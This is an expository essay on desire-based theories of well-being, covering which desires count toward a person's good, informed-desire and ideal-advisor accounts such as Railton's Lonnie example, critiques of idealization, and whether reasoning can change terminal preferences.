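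Suppose the father's wish for his sons to go to college has a strength of 100, and everything else he would get from a longer life adds up to 5,000. If he dies, his sons go to college and he gains 100. If he lives, he loses 100 but gains 5,000, for a net gain of 4,900. Living is far better for him, but he can know this and still choose to die.

A critic might reply that someone who vividly appreciated those totals would have to prefer the larger one. Heathwood answers with an example in which an evil genius offers a good Samaritan two lives. In one, she lives in luxury and loves it, and doesn't mind that everyone else is miserable. In the other, she toils and hates it, and takes no interest in how well everyone else is doing. The first life contains far more satisfied desire, but as she is now, she can't bring herself to choose it.

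The father gives up a long future, which makes his case easier for a summative theory. Heathwood also considers Alice, who badly wants to go dancing one Friday but volunteers at a soup kitchen because she thinks it right. If throughout the evening she most wants to be at the soup kitchen, she may seem to get more of what she wants by staying. Heathwood replies that the comparison should use the desires she would have had at the disco, where she might have wanted very much to be dancing to that song with that person. The critic could stipulate that she would have spent the whole night at the disco wishing she were at the soup kitchen, but then it's no longer clear that she gave anything up by volunteering.

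That seems right about Alice. The pizza case from the previous section is harder, because the person keeps craving the slice and preferring that the friend had it. In his later work, Heathwood grants that appealing to future desires doesn't help here, and instead counts only what a person finds attractive.

So a summative theory allows for self-sacrifice, but it still counts the sons' education as a gain of 100 for their dead father and the stranger's recovery as a gain for Parfit.

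### Which desires could a theory leave out?

Overvold proposed that a desire bears on a person's good only if it is for something that could not be the case at a given time unless she existed at that time. A wish to eat a good meal counts. Parfit's wish that the stranger recover doesn't, because the stranger could recover without Parfit, and neither does any wish about what happens after one's death.

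Heathwood objects that this test excludes a sports fan's desire for her team to win. The team could win even if she didn't exist, but she may hope for the win as intently as she hopes for anything about herself. The test also lets in too much. Sobel points out that a person can't do her duty or keep her promise unless she exists, so her desires to do these things pass the test even when acting on them leaves her much worse off. Brandt (1991), in *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice*, noted that on this view, doing the right thing could turn out never to go against a person's interests.

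Parfit suggested counting only desires about one's own life, a view he called the Success Theory. Lukas replies that Parfit might have wanted *to live in a world where the stranger recovers*. On the surface, this desire is about his own life, but its fulfilment seems no more relevant to his good than that of the plain desire that the stranger recover. A defender of the theory could call this a verbal trick, but would then need to explain what makes a desire really about one's own life.

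Another option is to count only a person's aims. Griffin contrasted his wish that a stranger on a train succeed with his desire that his children prosper, which was one of the central aims of his life. This option fits Judy's case well, since the institution was her life's work. But the sports fan is a counterexample here too, because winning the match is the team's aim, not the fan's.

Lukas also doubts that having an aim makes enough of a difference. In his version of the story, Parfit becomes determined to save the stranger, offers some encouraging words, and dies while enrolling in medical school. Years later the stranger remembers those words, takes the medicine and recovers, so Parfit has achieved his aim. Lukas sees no reason why someone who thought the recovery was irrelevant to Parfit's good in the original story should change their mind about this one.

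A third filter counts only fulfilments the person is aware of. It gives plausible results for the fan, who watches her team win, and for Parfit, who never hears about the stranger. Heathwood thinks it more plausible that Parfit benefits if he does learn of the recovery. But Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, thinks the recovery still wouldn't make him better off, even if he had kept wishing for it for years.

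The usual counterexample to the awareness filter is an undiscovered affair. A man cares a great deal that his wife is faithful, but she has an affair and he never finds out. If the affair harms him anyway, then unnoticed frustrations matter. In Thomas Nagel's more extreme case, a businessman's wife, children and colleagues all despise him but pretend otherwise. Lukas argues that an awareness filter can't explain what is wrong with this man's life, since he couldn't tell real love from the imitation. But a man whose family does love him presumably knows it, so a theory that requires both the fact and the awareness of it implies that the businessman is missing a great benefit. On that theory, though, the deception itself isn't bad for him, and many people think it is.

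The last of the common filters excludes altruistic and moral desires. Sidgwick, for example, considered only what a man desires "for himself—not benevolently for others". But devoted parents seem to benefit when their children do well, even if they want this for the children's sake. And a campaigner who deeply wants justice surely gains something when she sees it done. Sobel adds that some desires are neither moral nor closely tied to one's own good. His examples include loyalty to a nation or a university department, and an imagined desire to promote the welfare of everyone named David.

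### Wanting something for your own sake

Barrett thinks these filters rely on the wrong feature of a desire. Philosophers usually treat a desire as a relation between a person, the thing wanted and a strength. Barrett adds a fourth element, the *target*, which is whoever the person wants the thing for. A father might want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own, and the daughter could reasonably care which. Both desires can be terminal and equally strong. Barrett proposes that something is good for a person to the extent that she wants it for *her own* sake, which is different from wanting it for *its* own sake.

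In Parfit's example, he wants a stranger to recover for the stranger's sake, so the recovery does Parfit no good. Parents often want their children to do well both for the children's sake and for their own, so they benefit when their children do well. The father with the life insurance acted for his sons' sake.

Wanting something for someone's sake sounds like wanting it because it is good for them, so the account may be circular. Barrett replies that we can want something for a person's sake without wanting it because it is good for them. A parent might tell a prosperous but villainous son, "I want you to be a good person for your own sake, even if it makes you worse off." This answers the objection but creates a difficulty. Suppose the son comes to want the same thing for his own sake, even if it makes him worse off. Barrett's account then implies that becoming good benefits him in at least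 one respect, whatever he thinks about it. The proposal works best if people don't want things for their own sake in this self-denying way, but Barrett's example suggests that they can.

### Accepting that remote wishes count

Lukas gives up the search for a filter and argues that Parfit does benefit. On his view, what is good for Parfit is the combination of his wanting the recovery and its happening, and that combination involves him. Lukas points out that the theory doesn't imply that the recovery by itself is good for Parfit.

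Shelly Kagan argued that a benefit to a person must make a difference to the person, meaning to his body or mind. Lukas replies that well-being belongs to a person's life, which includes much outside his body and mind. An exact duplicate of someone, alone in an otherwise empty universe, would have the same body and mind but no children, house or job, so he would not have the same life.

Lukas argues that remote wishes seem irrelevant because people have so many desires, perhaps millions or billions in a lifetime, many of them intense. A mild wish about a stranger would count for so little among these that people could easily think it didn't count at all.

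This works only for mild wishes. Heathwood discusses Fred Feldman's example of a woman called Lois, who overhears someone at a museum say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She agrees, and thinks no more about it. If the strength of a desire is measured by what she would give up to satisfy it, her desire not to be eaten is one of the strongest she has all day. A theory that counts every desire and measures strength this way implies that overhearing the remark made her day enormously better. Lukas could measure strength by feeling instead, but someone might feel very strongly about a remote matter.

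Ana feels strongly about her glacier. The table applies each view to three ways the story could go, and the glacier survives in all of them.

| Which terminal desires count | Ana never hears of it | She hears and is delighted | She campaigned for it but never hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | Better off | Better off | Better off |
| Those for things that require her existence | No difference | No difference | No difference |
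| Her aims | No difference | No difference | Better off |
| Those she knows have come true | No difference | Better off | No difference |
| Non-moral ones | Depends on why she wants it | Depends on why she wants it | Depends on why she wants it |
| Those she has for her own sake | Depends on whose sake | Depends on whose sake | Depends on whose sake |

The awareness filter probably gives the most natural answers in the first two columns. But the second column is poor evidence for it, because Ana is delighted there and a hedonist would also say that she is better off. The third column is like Judy's story except that it ends well, so people who think that the collapse harmed Judy should probably think that success benefits Ana. Knowing all of Ana's terminal preferences would not be enough to decide whether she benefits. Depending on the view, one would also need to know what she did about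 the glacier, what she heard, or for whose sake she cared.

### Should morality weigh well-being or what people care about?

If a person's good leaves out some of what she cares about, anyone trying to take her into account has to choose between her good and what she cares about. Sobel argues that this choice is a problem for moral theories that tell people to promote everyone's well-being. He uses an example from Allan Gibbard to show that counting all her preferences as part of her well-being doesn't avoid the problem.

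Iago and Desdemona are dividing a cake. Iago wants all of it. Desdemona would happily eat the whole cake if it would otherwise go to waste, but she thinks an even split is fair and prefers that. Someone who treats both preferences as measures of well-being might split the difference, giving Iago three-quarters and Desdemona one-quarter. If Desdemona accepts this method and so comes to prefer the new division, repeating it leaves her with an eighth, then a sixteenth, and eventually almost nothing. The economist Kenneth Arrow agreed that "penalizing altruists hardly seems reasonable", but admitted that he found it hard to state a coherent position.

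Sobel's solution, the *autonomy principle*, is to let each person decide which of her concerns others should weigh on her behalf, once she is informed and knows how they will combine those concerns with everyone else's. Desdemona's preference for an even split was about how things should turn out overall. Had she known that someone would balance it against Iago's greed, she would have put forward her liking for cake instead. Sobel doesn't offer this as a theory of well-being, because the success of a project can make a person's life go better even if she wants to complete it without anyone's help.

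Suppose a friend has money to spend on Ana's behalf, and can pay for either piano lessons or work to protect the glacier. If the lessons would do more for her well-being, a theory that weighs only well-being implies that the friend should pay for them, even if Ana would much rather the money went to the glacier. Sobel thinks the friend should fund the glacier work instead. He compares ignoring her choice to a waiter who takes an order for salad, asks what the customer would want if health didn't matter, and brings ice cream.

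Amartya Sen objected that an idealist's readiness to sacrifice himself completely for a cause doesn't entitle others to ignore his well-being. Sobel calls this a powerful objection, but thinks it shows only that people's basic needs should always count. Others can reasonably disregard an idealist's loss when he gives up great coffee for the sake of the rain forest, but not when he is starving.

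## Should we ask what you would want if you were fully informed?

A person may want the life he has only because he knows no other. Roger Crisp, writing in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes an orphan who began training as a monk at the earliest possible age and has led a very sheltered life. He can stay in the monastery or leave to work as a cook or a gardener at a grange, and he stays because he has no idea what the other two lives would be like. He wants to be a monk for its own sake, and he wants it for himself, so the filters in the previous section don't exclude his desire. But he might well be better off as a gardener.

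The informed-desire theory handles this case by appealing to what the monk would want if he knew all three lives. A summative version of the actual-desire theory can handle it too. If he would come to love gardening, the desires he would satisfy in the garden count towards his total, even though he has none of them yet. So the monk is a counterexample to a global theory, which is based on the life he now prefers, but not to every theory based on actual desires. But a summative theory gives no grounds for criticizing the preference itself. The monk prefers the monastery to something he can't picture, and many philosophers think such a preference should carry little weight in deciding what is good for him.

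### The forecast and the plan

In Sidgwick's early form of the theory, a thing is better for a person the more strongly she would desire it under two conditions. The first, which Heathwood quotes, is that she has "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like. The second is that she thinks of it as something she could get by acting.

In 1971 John Rawls applied the idea to a whole life. He held that a person's good depends on the most rational long-term plan of life for him, which is the plan he would choose after reflecting carefully, in the light of all the relevant facts, on what it would be like to carry out each plan. The person would choose the plan that best realized his "more fundamental desires". Rawls therefore seems to use information mainly to choose between plans, while Sidgwick's forecast could change any desire.

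A common modern definition is closer to Sidgwick's:

> X is good in itself for S if and only if S would want X for its own sake if she knew and vividly appreciated all the relevant non-evaluative facts.

The facts have to be non-evaluative because a list that included "gardening is good for you" would already contain the answer. The appreciation has to be vivid because people can know a great deal about something without wanting it. Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, imagines someone who believes his friends when they tell him, truly, that opera would enrich his life, and who still has no desire to go. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, makes a similar point about choosing between two films. You can know all about both and still not know what effect they would have on you. (Richard Brandt's version has people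 confront their desires with the facts repeatedly, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy.)

Noggle describes how the theory's requirements grow. Cathy doesn't want a cat because she wrongly believes she is allergic, so the theory has to correct false beliefs. Dave is lonely and would love a cat but has never thought of getting one, so the theory also has to supply missing information. The man who has never been to an opera needs experience, and some tastes take training. Someone too shy to enjoy stand-up comedy, or too impatient to enjoy being a parent, might find it immensely rewarding if he had a different character. Each correction seems reasonable given the earlier ones, but after all of them, the person whose wants determine Dave's good may have a different education and temperament from Dave.

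There is also no neutral way to correct someone's character. A belief is correct if it is true, but there is no similar test for a correct personality. Noggle says that if he became more spiritual, he might want a life of meditation, and if he became more worldly, he might leave philosophy to get an M.B.A. We could call one of these changes an improvement only if we already knew which life was better for him.

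### Giving Griffin caviar

James Griffin thought that if he fully appreciated everything he could want, many of his wants would change. He might want caviar, for example. But he hadn't acquired the taste, and he wrote that "you would do me no favour by giving me caviar now". The definition above implies that it would be a favour, because he would want the caviar if he were informed. Heathwood suggests that the theory is no longer internalist about well-being here, since the caviar doesn't appeal to the actual Griffin at all.

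The standard response is to ask what the informed Griffin would want for the actual Griffin, rather than for himself. The informed Griffin becomes an *ideal advisor*, who can love caviar and still see that it would be wasted on someone who has no taste for it.

Railton gave the best-known version of this theory in 1986. In the formulation that Shemmer quotes, a person's good consists in "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue", if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information and made no mistakes in reasoning. Call the person A and his fully informed self A+. Then:

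> X is good for A if and only if A+, considering A's situation, would want A to want X.

*Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) presents this as an attempt to avoid the mistake of defining something by what would be true under some condition, when meeting that condition would change the thing being defined. For example, A+ already knows everything, so he has no desire to learn more. If A's good were whatever A+ wanted for himself, learning would never be good for A. But A+ may well want A to want to learn.

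### Lonnie's glass of milk

Railton illustrates the theory with Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable and homesick in a foreign country. Lonnie craves something familiar, a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated, or that milk is hard to digest and would further upset his stomach and worsen the dehydration. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed self, knows both. He also knows that clear fluids would quickly help, that feeling better would ease the homesickness, and how distasteful Lonnie would find the fluids. Given all this, he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids rather than milk. So clear fluids are good for Lonnie, although he doesn't want them.

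According to Railton, though, this is true because of facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances, not because Lonnie-Plus would have the wish. The same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would have it. Railton compares the relationship to sweetness. People find sugar sweet because of facts about sugar and about how people are made. To that extent, Lonnie-Plus's wish is only a sign of Lonnie's good. But we pick out the relevant facts by asking what would move a fully informed Lonnie, so the theory still depends on his desires.

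Lonnie can also learn what is good for him without an advisor. As Railton continues the story, Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. Then he notices a sign for 7-Up, buys a bottle, likes it and drinks several more. The next morning he feels much better. After a few more trips like this, he wants clear drinks whenever he feels ill abroad, though he may never work out why. Railton thinks trial and error often brings people's wants closer to their good in this way. If so, we should expect people ordinarily to be better judges of their own interests than outsiders are. But he admits that someone can live out a normal life without ever recognizing some of his most fundamental interests.

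We can't learn much about terminal preferences from Lonnie's case, because he wants to settle his stomach and is mistaken about how to do it. An actual-desire theorist can agree that he should drink clear fluids. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, therefore introduces a case about something good in itself. David, who is also miserable abroad, feels like turning on the radio, though only boring news is on. Listening to music would be good for him in itself, but he doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment.

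Zhuang asks how we could know that the informed David would want him to go, and finds a problem with each possible answer:

1. If we can't know, the theory rests on an unexplained personal desire, and may be circular.
2. If we know because David already loves music, his good depends on his present state of mind, whereas Railton wanted it to be independent of that. This answer also doesn't cover people who fall in love with music the first time they hear it.
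3. If we know because David would love music once he was informed, this gives the actual David no reason to go, since he may have no feeling for music at all.

Railton could fairly reply to the first point, as Zhuang anticipates, that there can be a fact about what the informed David would want even if nobody else can discover it. He could answer the third by saying that the advisor would consider how the actual David would feel at the festival. If David would be bored all evening, the advisor would presumably want him to stay at home. But this answer assumes that the advisor cares whether David is bored.

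### What would the advisor want for you?

Heathwood points out that the advisor might not mind. Griffin's advisor could find Griffin's ignorance and poor taste pathetic, and think, "If I'm ever that ignorant and uncultivated, then shoot me". Or he might just want Griffin to have the caviar anyway. Railton asks the advisor to imagine being in the actual person's place, but the problem remains, because the advisor has contempt for what he himself would be in that place.

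We could stipulate that the advisor aims only at the well-being of the person he advises. But then what is good for Griffin is whatever someone who wants what is good for Griffin would want him to have. This is true, but it can't explain what Griffin's good is.

Shemmer thinks the problem goes beyond contempt, because the theory doesn't specify what standard the advisor should use. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, we don't conclude that cleaning it is good for the neighbour. Similarly, if an advisor wanted leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self, we wouldn't conclude that hard work was good for his actual self. We could require the advisor to want for his actual self whatever he wants for himself, except things his actual self wouldn't enjoy, but this adjustment relies on a view about what makes things worth having for a person, which the theory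 was supposed to provide. For instance, the advisor might leave out fancy wine because someone with a less sophisticated palate wouldn't enjoy it enough to justify the price.

Shemmer's own constraint is that the advisor may want for the actual person only what she could, at least in principle, reasonably accept. At a minimum, someone she has good reason to trust must be able to see the justification for it. Suppose the advisor has gone through a religious conversion that his information permits but doesn't require. He would like her to convert too, but this would be unreasonable from her perspective, so he can't justifiably want it for her. The constraint doesn't mention well-being, so it isn't circular. But Shemmer argues that the resulting notion of a person's good falls short of the ordinary one, because it ignores changes of desire that the advisor could never justify to her.

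Another option is to explain care without mentioning well-being. Stephen Darwall suggested in 2002 that something contributes to a person's well-being if one ought to want it for her sake, insofar as one cares for her. If we can understand caring about someone without having a theory of her good, then an account that appeals to a caring advisor is not circular. But a person's good would then depend on what people who care about her *ought* to want, and no longer only on what anyone would want.

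### Can anyone know what every life is like?

A fully informed advisor would have to know what each possible life would be like from the inside. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), argued that this is impossible. His argument, applied to Ana, goes roughly like this:

1. To rank the lives Ana could lead, her advisor must know what each would be like for her.
2. Descriptions of some lives are not enough for this, so the advisor must live them.
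3. If the advisor lives them one after another and remembers them all, the memories change what the later lives are like.
4. If the advisor forgets each life before starting the next, she will judge them from different points of view, and her judgements may conflict.
5. So the advisor can't produce one correct ranking.

Sobel (2009) gives the example of first kisses in *Subjectivism and Idealization*. An advisor who wanted to compare all of Ana's possible first kisses would have to experience many of them, but after one kiss she could no longer experience another as somebody who had never kissed anyone. If the advisor forgot each kiss and recovered all the memories at the end, she would still have to compare them from some point of view, and it isn't clear which point of view would be right.

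*Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) raises a related problem, which Norlin's (1995) review explains using ice cream. You can easily compare licorice with peach because trying one flavour doesn't change your tastes. But a woman who is deciding whether to spend her life attending closely to other people's feelings or stubbornly ignoring them is also choosing which sensibilities to develop, and a normal person can fully appreciate either life only if she is already a certain sort of person. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own with which to prefer one of them.

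One reply is to require less information. Norlin observes that the objection applies only if "full information" means everything about the options. If it means everything the person is capable of knowing, Rosati might accept the theory herself. He also thinks she has found difficult problems with the idea of an ideal advisor but hasn't proved that one is impossible. However, it is hard to choose a more modest standard without already having a view about which mistakes matter. For example, the monk could learn about gardening in a month, but he might need ten years to learn how it feels to have spent that long as a gardener.

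*Against utilitarianism*, an online essay by Gwern, responds that Sobel demands too much by requiring that the advisor never make a mistake, since any theory of how people should choose will apply to some cases that are too hard for them to get right. The essay also describes replies from several theses. Stephen Campbell compares lives in pairs and accepts a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise, as when people rank flavours of ice cream. Anton Tupa argues that an advisor can assess a life without taking up the point of view of someone living it, because he doubts that knowing what something is like matters much for evaluating it.

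Allowing the advisor to make mistakes works better for practical advice than for a theory of what makes things good. Ana can sensibly take advice from someone who knows most of what her options would be like. But according to the theory, her good depends on what the advisor would want. If the advisor misunderstands one of the lives, Ana's good would depend on that mistake, which informed desires were meant to prevent. It is easier to accept that some lives have no definite ranking. Railton allows for ties of this kind, since he thinks several sets of wants might appeal equally to an advisor.

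### Why should a person listen to the advisor?

Even if a fully informed advisor could exist and meant well, she may care about different things from the person she advises. In Rosati's other argument, a woman freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how this makes the friends feel, her advisor has to empathize with them, and may then want her to stop. But the woman lacks empathy, so the advisor's wishes may not move her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and sees no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of himself wants him to. Similarly, the philosopher Mark Johnston said he might coherently reply "So what?" on learning that an ideal observer disagrees with him.

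Whether people would ignore their advisors is partly an empirical question, as Norlin notes. People often take advice from those who know more. Sobel points out that visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and that it would be strange to refuse because any desires formed this way would be alien. But the locals only have to know more than the visitor about the town's restaurants, whereas the woman's advisor uses emotional capacities that the woman lacks to judge how she should treat her friends.

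Rosati thinks the advisor's reactions can have authority even if the advisor isn't the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as the informed standpoint addresses the concerns that led the person to seek it. Many people want to be different, and this gives them a reason to listen to someone who is. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati partly by treating such personal ideals as part of what already motivates a person. If the tactless woman wishes she were kinder, her advisor's empathy serves something she cares about, but the objection still applies if she has no such wish.

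Noggle thinks the theory goes wrong by modelling well-being on truth. Ideal conditions for belief can leave out everything peculiar to the believer, because what is true for one person is true for everyone. But what makes one person well off may do nothing for another, so the more a theory removes to correct someone's desires, the less reason there is to think the remaining desires concern *her* good.

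### Why idealize at all?

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks why anyone who thinks that desires make things good would want to improve them. He compares desires to a watch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to charge the watch's battery, because the time doesn't depend on the watch and a working watch is more likely to match it. But if the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and charging the battery would be pointless. Similarly, it makes sense to inform a person's desires if they are evidence of some independent fact about her good. But if her desires make things good for her, there seems to be no such fact for them to match.

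Informed desires seem to fit people's judgements about well-being better than actual desires do. Enoch accepts this for the sake of argument, but he thinks that adjusting a theory merely to get the right answers is ad hoc. People also try to inform themselves before deciding what is good for them, and Enoch thinks they do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent truth to find. He grants that his objection doesn't work against someone who openly proposes to revise the ordinary idea of value. Sobel notes that this is a large concession, since Railton, Brandt and others offered their theories as revisions of that kind.

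Sobel's own answer is that information helps us get an independent fact right, namely what the option would be like. To find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best, we might cleanse her palate between flavours and make sure that she can't still taste her toothpaste. We can do this without knowing which flavour she will prefer, and without supposing that her favourite is anything more than the one she likes best. Similarly, a woman might desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that the marriage would be unhappy. Sobel thinks that she wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it and, in a sense, not the marriage as it would be. He adds that someone rigging a theory to give certain answers would be unlikely to choose one that makes the answers so hard to discover.

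This is a good reason to idealize a person's information, but it gives less support to other improvements, such as making her calmer or more consistent. It also relies on the perfect forecast, and Sobel had argued in 1994 that no advisor could have one for every life. He accepts that an idealization loses this justification to the extent that it can't provide the forecast. Enoch was not convinced, as the title of his reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, makes clear.

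Dale Dorsey and Eden Lin disagree about whether theories of this kind need idealization. Dorsey ties a person's good to what she values, and thinks her attitudes may have to be made coherent before we can say what that is. This idealization works with her own outlook and doesn't require her to know everything. Lin argues that idealization is unnecessary, because we can ask whether a person would favour something in the situation in which she gets it. Sobel imagines that he has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tried it. On Lin's view, eating it would be good for him, because he would like it when he ate it. Marrying the sweetheart would not be good for the woman if she would dislike being married to him. Neither answer depends on what anyone would want if fully informed.

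### Who decides which informed self counts?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises further doubts about idealization, which concern value in general but apply to well-being too. He imagines a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This idealized Carlsmith wants to fill the world with patterns of light that bounce off tiny mirrors and compute something the actual Carlsmith has no concept for. He says it would be a terrible mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead, though the actual Carlsmith can see the appeal of the puppies. The idealized Carlsmith may have discovered something precious, or he may have gone wrong. To decide, we would need to know whether the process that produced him was the right one.

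Full information alone may not identify the right process. Suppose a novel contains no false statements or errors of logic but turns its readers into egoists. An altruist may regard it as brainwashing before she reads it and as a revelation afterwards. The order in which people learn things may matter too. Railton hoped that we could work out what a fully informed person would want by adding one belief at a time, but he admitted that this assumes the order makes no difference, which he called "a big 'if'".

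Letting people's actual attitudes determine which process counts is a problem because people can be torn about this as well, and they can choose badly. Someone might prefer a process that never lets him discover that his present beliefs are false. Asking instead which process he would choose after being idealized is circular, like choosing a voting system by a vote under the best voting system. This test also excludes very few processes, since successful brainwashing could leave him convinced that it had improved his understanding.

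Carlsmith doesn't think this makes idealization useless. Different processes might lead to similar results, and even if they don't, the idealized versions of him may agree about many things. None of the people he could plausibly become would want to devote his resources to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him, whatever they think about the mirrors. It seems reasonable to accept this much indeterminacy in a theory of well-being too. Ana's possible advisors might disagree about whether she should become a pianist or a painter, but still agree that either would be better for her than addiction.

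Carlsmith also worries that the theory makes people too passive. If a fully informed woman believes that she should do whatever she would do if fully informed, she has to find out what she will do, which is what she was trying to decide. He concludes that people must create some of their values by choosing, and that imaginary selves are only advisors whom they may ignore. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could simply reject that self. His view is more plausible for values than for well-being. The monk can ignore the version of himself who has tried gardening, but that decision doesn't make the monastery the better life for him.

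### Actual desires or informed ones?

An actual-desire theorist can often explain apparent mistakes without idealizing. Dave has no desire for a cat, but he presumably wants not to be lonely, and a cat would help. Donald Hubin suggests that being disappointed by what you thought you wanted may be a sign that you never wanted it for its own sake. The theories differ more clearly when a person stays ignorant. Suppose Ana wants Ben's company for its own sake, and often has it. Ben reports everything she says to the secret police. The reports have no consequences, and she never finds out, but if she knew, she would want nothing to do with him.

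| Case | Summing actual desires | What the informed self wants for himself or herself | What the ideal advisor wants for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monk leaves and comes to love gardening | Better off | Better off, if he would want this life when informed | Better off, if the advisor wishes him well |
| Griffin gets caviar now and dislikes it | No benefit | Benefit | No benefit, if the advisor wishes him well |
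| Ana spends time with Ben and never learns the truth | Benefit | No benefit | Depends on what the advisor cares about |

Of these cases, Ben's best supports the informed-desire theory. Many people would say that his company does Ana less good than she thinks, even if she enjoys it. An actual-desire theorist could reply that she really wants the company of a friend and isn't getting it. That may be true of most people in her position, but she could also just want to be with Ben. The informed-desire theory explains more directly how she could be wrong about an end as well as about the means to it. But its defenders have to say what counts as full information and what the advisor should want, while an actual-desire theorist doesn't. Full information also doesn't rule out pointless aims, since a fully informed mathematician might still want above all to count blades of grass.

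Crisp objects to treating things as good for a person when they don't actually want them but would if informed. Giving Griffin the caviar satisfies no desire he has. Crisp argues that a theory on which it still benefits him is really "an objective list theory with a desire-based epistemology". The caviar would be good for Griffin whether or not he wanted it, and his informed desires would only be evidence of that. A defender can reply that the hypothetical desire makes the caviar good, and that what is good will vary with what different people would want. This reply is harder for Railton to give because he thinks that facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make the fluids good for him. Crisp's alternative is to count only a person's actual desires. But then gardening does the monk no good until he begins to want that life, and once he does, the actual-desire theory also implies that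 it is good for him.

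## Can reasoning change what someone wants for its own sake?

Terminal preferences, the things people want for their own sake, clearly change. People fall in love, lose their faith and tire of chess, and a monk who leaves his monastery to work in a garden may come to love gardening for its own sake. It is less clear that reasoning can cause such a change. The monk might come to love gardening just by spending a summer outdoors. It is an even stronger claim that reason can require the change, so that a monk who thought the matter through and still wanted the same things would be making a mistake.

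*Instrumentalism* is the view that we can use reason to assess the means to our ends but not the ends themselves. David Hume wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", and that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1954 that reason "has nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends".

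### The argument for instrumentalism

The reasoning behind the view goes roughly like this:

1. Beliefs alone never produce a want.
2. So reasoning can lead a person to a new want only by starting from a want she already has.
3. Whatever she comes to want in this way, she wants for the sake of the earlier want.
4. A terminal preference does not rest on any other want.
5. So nobody can reach a terminal preference by reasoning.

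In Yudkowsky's penicillin calculation, new beliefs about the drug change whether someone wants to give it to her sister, but not how much she values her sister's life.

The first premise draws on a difference between beliefs and intentions. Someone who believes she went shopping on Wednesday should drop the belief if she finds that she didn't. But someone who intends to go shopping on Wednesday needn't drop the intention when she finds that she hasn't gone yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* points out. Wants are like intentions in this way. If reasoning is a matter of getting the facts right, it is hard to see how reasoning alone could create a state of mind that isn't meant to fit the facts.

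Scanlon and others think this proves less than it seems to. Changing a belief in response to good evidence already takes some basic disposition to respond to reasons. Perhaps the same disposition can lead someone from judging that a thing is worth wanting to wanting it. Suppose a man reads about how farmers keep hens, concludes that the hens' suffering matters, and begins to want it to stop. An instrumentalist can say that he must already have wanted animals not to suffer. That may be true, but if the only evidence for the earlier want is the later one, the instrumentalist could give the same reply in any case. Schmidtz makes a similar complaint about the theory that everyone is always selfish, which no counterexample can refute because it predicts nothing.

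Some people are drawn to instrumentalism because they doubt that a scientific view of the world leaves room for objective standards for judging ends. But "take the means to your ends" is also a standard that is supposed to apply to people whether or not they care about it. A consistent sceptic would give it up too, and the encyclopedia suggests that this may have been Hume's real position. So anyone who wants to criticize means but not ends needs another reason to treat them differently.

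In *Instrumentalism*, Fehige (2001) asks us to imagine a man who rightly thinks that taking an aspirin would fulfil no desire he has ever had or will have. If this man asks why he should take it, there is very little to say to him. Fehige concludes that reasons for action come from desires, and that reason gives no grounds for preferring a desire to collect stamps to a desire to collect coins. He thinks there is nothing irrational even about a desire to drink paint, provided that the person has fully imagined drinking it and that it doesn't interfere with anything else she wants.

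Fehige's version still leaves a lot of room for revising ends. Someone who wants her desires fulfilled has good reason to have desires she can fulfil, and so to get over a man who will never love her back. Fehige quotes Epictetus's advice to want events to happen as they do happen. He doesn't think people should change projects often, because each new project needs new skills, tools and friends, and enthusiasm runs out after a while. But if a change would be worthwhile, he sees no reason not to make it, as long as the person would still be the same person afterwards. He denies only that reason ever favours one end over another on grounds other than the fulfilment of desires.

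### Making a vague end definite

Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, argues that Aristotle allowed for deliberation about what an end consists in, as well as about the means to it. Aristotle said that people deliberate about what is "toward the end", which sounds like instrumentalism, but Wiggins reads the phrase as covering both. He also takes Aristotle to have thought that specifying the end is partly an intellectual problem. Aurel Kolnai defended a similar view in *Deliberation Is of Ends*.

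Ana wants to play the piano well, but she may never have decided what playing well means. She first tries the idea that it means playing difficult pieces without mistakes. After a month, she notices that this leaves out everything she loves in her favourite recordings. She then tries the idea that it means letting a listener hear how a piece fits together, and this seems right to her. From then on, she wants to play that way for its own sake, and she stops playing showpieces.

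If this description is fair, the fourth premise is false, because Ana's new preference is terminal but is based on a vaguer one. The premise requires more than the definition of a terminal preference does, since a person can want something for its own sake and also as part of something larger. Aristotle thought people wanted honour in this way.

Schmidtz doubts that specifying an end counts as deliberation about ends. A man can choose between ties without asking whether he should wear a suit at all, and Ana has likewise worked out only how to play well, not whether to. That is true, and specifying an end won't by itself lead anyone to abandon it. But the suit is definite before the man picks a tie, whereas Ana's end became definite only when she specified it.

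An instrumentalist can also say that Ana discovered what she had wanted all along. This is plausible because her love of those recordings already favoured one answer. It's less plausible for a student who wants to be "successful" and decides, after much thought, that this means being free to choose her own work, though she could as easily have decided that it means having her colleagues' respect. If nothing about her settled the matter in advance, she had nothing to discover, but it is also hard to see how reason required her answer. The encyclopedia defends this kind of reflection but concedes that it has no straightforward criteria of success.

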